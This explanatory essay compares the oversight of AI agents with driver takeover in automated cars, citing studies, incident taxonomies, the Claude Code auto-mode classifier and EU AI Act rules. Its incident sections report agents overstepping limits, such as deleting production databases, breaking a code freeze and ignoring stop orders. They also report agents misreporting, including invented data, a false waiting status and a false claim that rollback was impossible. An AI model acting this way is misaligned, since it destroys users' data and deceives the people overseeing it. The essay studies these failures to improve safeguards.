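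Experience seems to change how people oversee an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for moments when they are needed.

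That would be better than with Level 2 cars, whose drivers reported getting more distracted as they gained experience. But interruptions show only what users noticed, and users made 17% of them because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People who have completed 750 sessions are also a self-selected group.

### Errors without a takeover request

A Level 3 driver can rely on the car to request a takeover for most problems. Agents also stop to ask questions, but it is unclear how often. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. In Anthropic's own data, the agent asked more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The developers in Baumann's public collection were early adopters, so the two groups of users may differ.

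Many of these questions also have little in common with a takeover request. In Anthropic's data, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval for an action in only 11%. A closer equivalent is in Claude Code's auto mode, where the agent goes back to asking for manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

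An agent can only ask for help with a problem that it or its software detects. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed, but no response corrected the error. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague in a simulated software company, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, so a user who glanced at the screen would have seen nothing unusual.

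The software around an agent can hide a breakdown from the user. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the software then delivered a final answer that no agent had produced. To a user, this would have looked like a finished result. By contrast, a Level 3 car that loses the ability to drive has to request a takeover or stop.

A driver who looks up can see a lorry across the road without knowing anything about the car's software. An agent's user often has only a log to look at, and most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed found such logs illegible. One interviewee without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." There is therefore no clear way to show that an attentive user would have caught an agent's mistake in time, as there is for a driver and a hazard on the road.

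On the other hand, an agent's user can often catch an error after it has happened. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected, rejected or complained about the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts. Users therefore catch many errors, but this figure doesn't include the ones they miss. The researchers note that users typically found errors only when they inspected the output.

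### Time to act

The average driver takeover time of 2.72 seconds is almost no use for understanding agents, because an approval prompt has no deadline and an agent that gets no answer normally does nothing. The danger with agents is that people answer too quickly. Programmers who resolved silent errors spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't, whereas a driver who took twice as long to respond could crash.

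Waiting can be sensible even after an agent makes a mistake. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web or using desktop software. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one run, the agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem at the next step and soon reopened the airline's website.

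A user who stepped in at every error would therefore have intervened unnecessarily about half the time. But in the web tasks, the agent recovered from only 66 of 201 errors. An error counts as recovered if it no longer prevents the agent from completing the task. By this definition, an agent that emails the wrong person and then the right one has recovered, but the wrong person still has the message.

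When an agent doesn't have to ask first, it can act faster than anyone can respond. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a case at the company PocketOS, where an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task. The agent used an access key that was meant for managing web domains but also permitted destructive changes. In about nine seconds, it deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

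A Level 3 driver normally gets at least ten seconds after a takeover request, while PocketOS got no request. An agent's user can have unlimited time to respond or almost none, depending on whether the agent has to ask before it acts, and faster average reactions wouldn't help much in either case.

### Taking control and undoing the damage

Licensed drivers have shown that they can drive, and the brake pedal is in the same place in every car. People who delegate a task to an agent may never have done that task. If a coding agent gets stuck halfway through a database change, a user who can't program may be able to stop it but not finish the job. We can therefore learn little about agent users from studies of drivers' skill, but the finding that starting to act isn't the same as regaining control still applies.

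The best argument that agents are easier to oversee than cars is that users can undo many of an agent's actions. Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its technology. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About half the actions were in software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher in other fields.

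Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include at least one. If a task takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real actions aren't independent, and most irreversible actions do no harm, but users can't count on undoing everything an agent does in a long session.

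Users also need to know what to undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Some of an agent's actions make recovery impossible or affect other people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

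### Reasons to care

A driver who fails to take over may die, whereas an agent's user usually risks lost data, lost money or embarrassment. Sometimes the main victim is somebody else. Experiments with drivers may therefore overstate how motivated agent users are to take over, although participants in driving simulators also know they can't be hurt.

Bad experiences seem to make users more careful. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, some participants stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, particularly an irreversible one. They did this mostly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. But users have fewer bad experiences with more reliable agents.

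### How costly is a wrong assumption about the user?

The sixth assumption is that errors occur as often in use as in testing. Because of the prevalence effect, designers of both cars and agents have reason to doubt results from tests with many planted failures. Agents also produce far more decisions than cars do, so a rare danger can still occur every day among a product's users.

The rates in the following example are invented. Suppose that a product shows its users 500,000 approval prompts a day and that 1 in 10,000 is for a dangerous action. If N is the number of prompts, p the share that are dangerous and h the catch rate, then

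dangerous actions approved = N × p × (1 − h).

With these figures, users see 50 dangerous prompts a day. A designer who assumes users catch 90% of them expects 5 to be missed. If users catch only 13.6%, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, they miss about 43. Over a year, that is about 15,800 missed prompts instead of 1,800.

To get back to 5 approved dangerous actions a day with the lower catch rate, the company would have to reduce dangerous prompts to about 1 in 86,000. Letting users undo actions would help a lot, but it wouldn't correct the designer's mistake. If users could reverse nine in ten of the dangerous actions they approved, about 4.3 a day would still do lasting damage, compared with the 0.5 the designer expected.

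This calculation shows the consequences of a wrong assumption, not the effect of training. Nobody measured the 90% among trained evaluators, and the 13.6% may be too low for customers, who have more to lose than the paid testers did. It could also be too high, because someone who answers 50 prompts a day would see a dangerous one only about every 200 days, whereas every tester saw one in a single session.

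### What 695 incidents show

The most systematic source on how oversight of agents fails in practice is the taxonomy that Wang, Zhu and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University. They searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After they removed duplicates, 950 candidates remained. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases, for example because the system wasn't an agent or hadn't caused any harm.

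The researchers sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also recorded how much the system did on its own. In 453 incidents, autonomy was low, meaning a person was involved each time the system contributed. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed. The table shows the kinds of failure that matter most for taking over.

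| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
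| The people affected couldn't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |

Nobody could have intervened in time in 60 cases, 54 of which involved high autonomy. Such cases made up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1% of the low-autonomy ones. In one of the 54, somebody sent a financial company's agent a request that looked like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The company didn't require approval for such an export and logged it only after the data had gone.

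The failed attempts to stop a system or hand over control are spread more evenly across levels of autonomy. Many of the low-autonomy cases involved chatbots, such as Replika companions that continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. In a high-autonomy case, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

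These counts don't show how common each failure is among users. Journalists are more likely to report severe or strange incidents, and the records over-represent consumer products and English-language news. Errors that users caught in time or never noticed rarely appear. The collection is therefore useful for finding out how oversight can fail, but not for estimating what share of errors users catch.

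The search also missed an estimated 230 relevant cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. None of the 23 required a new category.

The contrast between low and high autonomy also calls for some caution. The incidents span ten years, and the high-autonomy ones come mainly from the later part, when the systems had changed. The high-autonomy group also combines users who had approved a plan with users who saw only a summary afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts, but the gap between 54 and 6 is still consistent with what happened at PocketOS.

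### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts. On 12 July he was delighted to have built a prototype in a few hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

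Lemkin's opinion changed on 18 July, when he found that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He then discovered that it had deleted his live database, apparently between two sessions. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran the destructive commands anyway.

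The agent then made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin tried it, and by 19 July he had his data back. The next day he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that freezes couldn't be enforced.

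Faster reactions would have made no difference, since Lemkin wasn't there and received no takeover request. He had tried to set a limit in advance, but the freeze was only an instruction to the agent and nothing enforced it. The data was saved because the deletion could be undone. A driver can tell whether the brakes work without relying on the car's report, but Lemkin asked the agent whether the deletion could be undone, and its false answer could easily have led him to give up.

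Lemkin later told Fortune that the same things would have happened if he had known more about AI, but that he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. Realistically, knowing more would have helped a user in his position shorten the crisis but not prevent the deletion.

### The deleted inbox

Unlike Lemkin, Summer Yue saw her agent going wrong while it was still running. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and had connected to her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her account, which gives this sequence:

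1. For weeks, she used the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well.
2. She then told it to check her real inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete, but added, "don't action until I tell you to".
3. The real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, which is the limited amount of text an AI model can work with at once. The agent condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost.
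4. The agent began deleting emails.
5. Yue noticed and sent messages from her phone to stop it, without success.
6. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes there.

The press accounts agree on the main events, but they all rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They differ on some details. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* counts two orders to stop, while Dataconomy lists three: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

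The extent of the damage is less certain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, whereas the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that a speaker at a technology conference a few days later said Yue had lost her entire inbox. The best-supported version is that the agent deleted a few hundred emails before she stopped it.

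The lost instruction is also Yue's own explanation. Another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed some.

Yue is an AI safety expert, but here she was an end user. She was paying attention, recognised the error and had good reason to care about it. She also had some time to act, since the deletions went on long enough for her to type several messages and run to another computer, but she was unable to take control. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Those weeks had also been a poor test, because a small inbox could not have filled the context window.

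According to Tom's Hardware, other people told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by sending just "stop". If they were right, the extra words in her messages may have kept the command from working.

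## Which safeguards work without a trained overseer?

Even Summer Yue, an attentive expert, couldn't stop her agent without running to her computer. Products for the public need safeguards that work for people with less knowledge and attention. One approach is to make the user a better overseer, for example with a camera that detects when a driver looks at a phone. Another is to rely less on the user, by blocking dangerous actions or making them reversible.

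### Cameras and alerts in cars

A Level 2 car can monitor its driver in two main ways. A sensor in the steering column registers small turns of the wheel, and a camera tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message, then adds sounds or vibrations. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

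The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent US non-profit, tested 14 partial driving automation systems. Its engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). In hands-free systems, they also held a phone-sized foam block. IIHS wants a car to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown. The slowdown must start within 35 seconds in any case.

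IIHS rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None met all the requirements for monitoring the driver, and seven didn't give two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. The best system, Lexus Teammate, sounded an alert after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Each category had at least one system that did well, so most of the weaknesses seem fixable with existing technology.

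These ratings measure how a car responds to an inattentive driver, not whether it prevents crashes. In IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*, Ford BlueCruise on the Mustang Mach-E has the top grade for attention reminders but a poor overall rating. The San Antonio driver crashed in the same model. He kept restarting the countdown with brief glances at the road, whereas IIHS's test driver looked away continuously.

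Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter test. According to the NTSB, a car can get a top rating only if it warns a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. Such a system would probably have warned the San Antonio driver about his pattern of glances. Euro NCAP also tests whether the car can detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, which Ford's camera couldn't do.

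The NTSB recommended in March 2026 that US regulators require similar abilities in all new Level 2 cars. Every new car in the European Union has had to include a distraction warning since July 2026 (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). It is too early to know whether the EU requirement has reduced crashes. Stricter alerts may annoy people into switching them off. Euro NCAP itself now says that irritating safety technology is a "turn-off" that must stop (McNamara, 2026, *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*).

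### Do drivers pay attention or just satisfy the alerts?

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to alerts as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied on the steering sensor alone. Its alerts began with a silent message on the central screen, which the driver could dismiss by nudging the steering wheel or turning a dial on it.

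| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |

In the moments around the first reminders, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things in week 4 than in week 1. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They had learned how long they could ignore the car before it issued an escalated alert or a lockout, so a carmaker that counted only those events would wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

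The sensor was a poor measure of attention. In about half of the cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder appeared. In 126 cases, drivers dismissed the reminder with a knee or another part of the body. The reminder also distracted drivers, who looked at the road 77% of the time just before it appeared and 56% of the time while it was showing.

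The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods around alerts, so they can't say how attention changed over whole trips. Still, the driver with 12 lockouts had them less often as the month went on, which suggests that losing the automation deters even persistent offenders.

A second study, summarised in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. One group, who drove after Volvo had updated the reminders, were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. IIHS had also changed how it recruited people, so this doesn't show that the update increased distraction, but the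 update didn't solve the problem.

Alerts change behaviour, and drivers learn to do whatever the sensor requires. A camera that requires two seconds of looking at the road therefore encourages more useful behaviour than a sensor that requires a nudge of the wheel, though it can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road.

Carmakers can also keep drivers involved without warnings, by letting them steer a little while the automation stays on. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. People who like to steer may choose such cars, and owners may not behave as they say they would.

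None of this suits a Level 3 car, whose driver is allowed to look away. The main protection there is the minimum risk manoeuvre, because it works even if the driver does nothing.

### Automated review of an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, which is a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take:

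1. If an action can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, it goes ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because users can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

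The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to get a dangerous action approved. It evaluates commands by what they would do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents.

More than twenty rules define what the classifier blocks, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, switching off security logs or interfering with other people's work. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared computing system. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to somebody else.

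The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first flagged. The first check alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped. With both stages, auto mode blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions but misses 17% of the overstepping. Anthropic accepted more missed overstepping so that there would be far fewer interruptions.

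When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without an interface for asking the user. This fallback makes sense, but it reproduces one of Bainbridge's ironies, because the user has to start making decisions when the agent is repeatedly attempting things that look dangerous, after a period in which they had no reason to follow its work.

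### How well does auto mode work in real use?

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers did much worse than auto mode. Anthropic also compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

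Apart from the possibility that people choose manual approval for riskier work, the percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Anthropic's systems flagged 10 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in

10 × 0.063 = 0.63 manual sessions per 10,000, and

30 × 0.024 = 0.72 auto-mode sessions per 10,000.

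In that case, manual approval would be slightly safer. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions were flagged in each mode, so the comparison supports auto mode but isn't conclusive.

Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. But the published safety data come only from Claude Code. People who use the other apps may never have programmed, and their agents may send messages or edit documents instead of running commands. Automated review might help these users even more, since they are less able to judge a technical prompt. But the classifier may also make different mistakes on their tasks, and nobody has published a comparison for them.

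Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), and some of its customers do. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on such systems. Users who can't tell which actions are sensitive must rely on the classifier alone.

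### Limits on what an agent can reach

An agent can't delete a database it can't access, however carelessly its user approves commands. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't reach other files or networks, or give it a key that can read data but not change it. Neither restriction depends on the user's attention. A narrower key would have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database.

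Software has to enforce the limit, because an agent can ignore an instruction such as Jason Lemkin's code freeze. Engineers at the robotics company Nuro, for example, block the most dangerous deletion commands in their settings, so the agent can't run them even if the classifier would have allowed them. Auto mode is also built never to approve certain actions, including sending code or passwords outside. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

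Sandboxes are inconvenient because somebody has to configure each new ability and, as Anthropic notes, giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. Users who find limits annoying tend to remove them. By June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as allowing every Python script. Many of them may not have realised how much they had permitted. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, which protects the users who wrote them.

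Employers can set limits on the agents their staff use. Gusto, for example, routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a system that restricts what the agents can do. A person who installs an agent at home has no employer to set such limits, so the maker's default settings matter much more.

Limits also can't prevent mistakes within the access a task requires. An agent tidying an inbox has to be able to move or delete emails, and it can choose the wrong ones.

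### Undo and delay

If users can reverse an action, they don't have to judge it correctly beforehand. Version control lets them reverse changes to code, and a recycle bin lets them restore deleted files. Undo suits ordinary users because it is often easier to recognise a bad result than to foresee one. For example, a person who can't read a deletion command will still notice that their photos are gone.

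Undo fails if the agent can also destroy the backups, as happened at PocketOS. It also may not cover the user's most recent work. Auto mode's classifier now receives a list of changes the user hasn't saved to version control before the agent runs a command that could discard them. Some actions can't really be undone. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead, but auto mode stopped it. If the report had gone online, deleting it later wouldn't have removed any copies people had already made.

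For actions like these, a product can add a delay, so that the user has time to cancel. How long it should be depends on how often the user looks. Suppose that a user checks on an agent every T hours, that errors occur at random times, and that the product holds each action for w hours. If the user recognises a share h of the errors they see, then

share of errors cancelled in time = h × min(1, w/T).

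A user who checks every eight hours and recognises half of the errors could cancel about 0.05% of them with a 30-second delay, about 6% with a one-hour delay, and 50% with an eight-hour delay. Short delays help someone who immediately regrets pressing "send", but they do almost nothing for a person who has left an agent to work alone. Long delays would defeat the purpose of many tasks, such as booking the last seat on a flight.

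Software teams already use a kind of delay with no time limit. At Nuro, an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. left three proposed code changes for an engineer to look at in the morning. Such changes normally take effect only when someone accepts them, so the engineer has no deadline to meet but still has to review the work properly.

### Fewer and larger decisions

A product can also ask for approval less often and about things people understand better. A plan such as "compare three airlines, then book the cheapest direct flight" is easier to judge than a series of clicks. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so they at least engage with plans more.

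In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often added personal preferences while the web agent Magentic-UI was planning. They also wanted it to ask more questions when a request was vague, preferably all at once. That seems a good use of the user's time, because only the user can answer questions about budget or diet.

However, a plan can't anticipate everything. For example, the agent guessed the price of a child's aquarium ticket, which nobody had planned for. Some participants also changed their minds when they saw partial results. Agents therefore have to return to the user when the plan changes, and participants asked to see clearly what had changed from the previous version. They also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal.

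Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a finding by He and colleagues that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately. Plan review is best at making sure the agent pursues the right goal, and other safeguards have to deal with errors in execution.

### Making failures visible

Since people miss silent errors, designers can try to make them easier to notice. One of the displays for Magentic-UI listed each requirement of the task, with a tick only if the agent had met it, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. One participant ranked this display first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other summaries were worded more confidently than was justified.

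Such a display is only as accurate as the information it uses. In the pizza-ordering task, a participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A checklist based on that log would have marked the missing item as added. A more reliable design would check the cart itself instead of relying on the agent's log.

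Better displays don't guarantee better oversight either, since the full interface based on this one didn't help people find more errors. Warnings of this kind probably work best when they interrupt the task. For example, an agent that can't find a price would have to stop and say so before giving a total.

### The automated external defibrillator

Leaving the harder decisions to the machine has worked in medicine. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, often because its rhythm has become chaotic, and an electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyses the rhythm and gives the user recorded instructions. The user attaches two sticky pads to the patient's chest, keeps clear and, on most models, presses a button when the device is ready.

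Medical experts once urged caution about letting the public use automated external defibrillators (AEDs). According to *A qualitative study to identify barriers to deployment and student training*, the American Heart Association did not clearly acknowledge their value and safety for lay rescuers until 2000. By then, researchers had compared children with professionals in a simulated emergency. CBS News reported that the fifteen sixth-graders received brief instructions on the pads. After one minute of instruction, the children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, compared with 67 seconds for paramedics, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*.

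*Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) cites research showing that each minute of delay reduces survival by about 10%, so the children's extra 23 seconds would reduce it by about 4%. That is a small loss if the alternative is to wait several minutes for an ambulance.

Beckers and colleagues tested 236 medical students in their first weeks at university, most of whom had no medical training. Without any instruction, 226 of them delivered a shock to a dummy, in 81 seconds on average. They placed the pads correctly in 86% of cases and kept safely clear in 94%. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, they averaged 57 seconds, though some of the improvement probably came from having done it before.

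Design details affected how well people used the devices. Three students with a fully automatic model failed the second test because its voice prompts confused them. They looked for a button to deliver the shock and switched the device off instead. Beckers and colleagues also cite a comparison of three AED models in which the share of misplaced pads ranged from 4% to 42%. The users of all three had almost no training, so training is unlikely to explain the difference.

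A Level 2 car handles the routine driving and leaves its owner to recognise rare failures, whereas an AED makes the difficult diagnosis and leaves its user a few simple physical steps. AED users are also unlikely to become complacent, because hardly anyone uses one regularly and a person lying on the floor is hard to ignore. The students in the tests had an easier task still, because the researchers told them that the patient was unconscious and not breathing. No device can determine the right answer for every task an AI agent does, but the AED is a good model for a narrow decision with a known danger, such as whether a command would erase a live database.

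### Does removing prompts take away the user's say?

Asking people before acting has benefits besides safety. Someone who approves each step knows, at least in principle, what is happening on their computer and can refuse for their own reasons. If a classifier decides instead, they may never learn there was a choice. The classifier can also misjudge what they want, for example by treating approval of one earlier action as consent to something more drastic. The user still has to live with the consequences, and as the engineer at Gusto put it, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

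But a prompt gives people a say only if they read and understand it. Most users approve nearly everything, and the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands too, so the prompts mainly shift the blame to the user. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that long records of an agent's steps similarly create "an illusion of accountability".

This reply is convincing for routine commands, which few people have opinions about, but much weaker for choices that depend on what the user wants. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies disagreed about what counted as a good result and changed their standards as they went along, so even a perfect classifier would have had to ask them. A product can drop the routine prompts and still ask about goals, money and messages to other people, and it can keep a readable record of what it did without asking. For example, the platform engineering manager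 at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve any Slack message or email that the agent tries to send to another person.

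## What does the law assume about the person in charge?

The engineer at Gusto assumes he is responsible for whatever his agent does, but the law is less definite. Some rules, which apply before a product goes on sale, set out who should oversee it and how, while others determine who pays after it causes damage. The rules differ considerably in how capable they assume the person in charge is.

### Oversight in the EU AI Act

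The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design has to enable the overseers to

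- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's emails after she told it to stop, so it would probably have failed the last requirement if the Act had applied to it.

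Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention testing the design on ordinary people. Its requirement about automation bias relies on awareness, which may not help much, since the explicit warning in Virk and Liu's experiment achieved little.

The Act also has rules for the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give those people support. These requirements describe a trained evaluator, or at least a trained employee.

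A private customer is not a deployer, because the definition in Article 3 leaves out anyone who uses AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Article 2 also exempts such people from deployers' obligations. Requiring training to use a holiday planner would be unreasonable, but the exemption also means that when a private person uses a high-risk system, nobody has a duty to make sure the overseer is competent.

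The provider still has to design for oversight. However, Article 14 describes that duty largely in terms of what the provider supplies to the deployer, and the Act defines "instructions for use" as information for the deployer. It's unclear how a company should apply these provisions when there is no deployer. One reasonable reading is that the design must then work for untrained people, since Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the context of use.

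*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies the exclusion of personal use as a boundary that needs particular attention. A freelancer who uses the same agent to answer clients and to book a family holiday is presumably a deployer only for the client work.

Another provision, on AI literacy, covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, but not its customers. Companies had to ensure sufficient literacy until a 2026 amendment weakened the requirement. They must now take measures to support literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

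### Is a consumer's agent high-risk?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general rules for AI systems, including the bans on harmful manipulation, cover agents, but that the high-risk requirements apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. The Act does not treat agents as a separate category.

An agent can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Or it may be intended for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Annex III does not list booking flights, tidying an inbox or ordinary programming, so an agent is not high-risk merely because it can erase all of its user's photos.

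But many agents are sold for almost any task. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. On this reading, a general-purpose agent could be high-risk even if most customers only use it to plan trips.

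Asking a human to approve the result doesn't change the classification. In one example from the European Commission's draft guidelines, recruiters can review and override an AI system's ranking of candidates, but the system is still high-risk because the ranking is a main input to their decision. In another, human review is formally part of a background check, yet the software's risk scores heavily influence who gets through. The Commission therefore recognises that a person can be involved without having much effect on the outcome. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several linked agents, because under the guidelines they are assessed together.

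The examples also show that similar tasks can be classified differently. A tool that helps a job-seeker improve their own CV is not high-risk, but one that ranks self-employed workers for consumers on an online platform is. The table applies this reasoning to four cases, assuming that each tool is sold only for the task shown. The parent and traveller cases are not from the guidelines.

| User and task | Must the provider design for oversight under Article 14? | Who must appoint a competent overseer? |
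|---|---|---|
| A company shortlists job applicants | Yes | The company |
| A parent shortlists nannies | Probably | Probably nobody |
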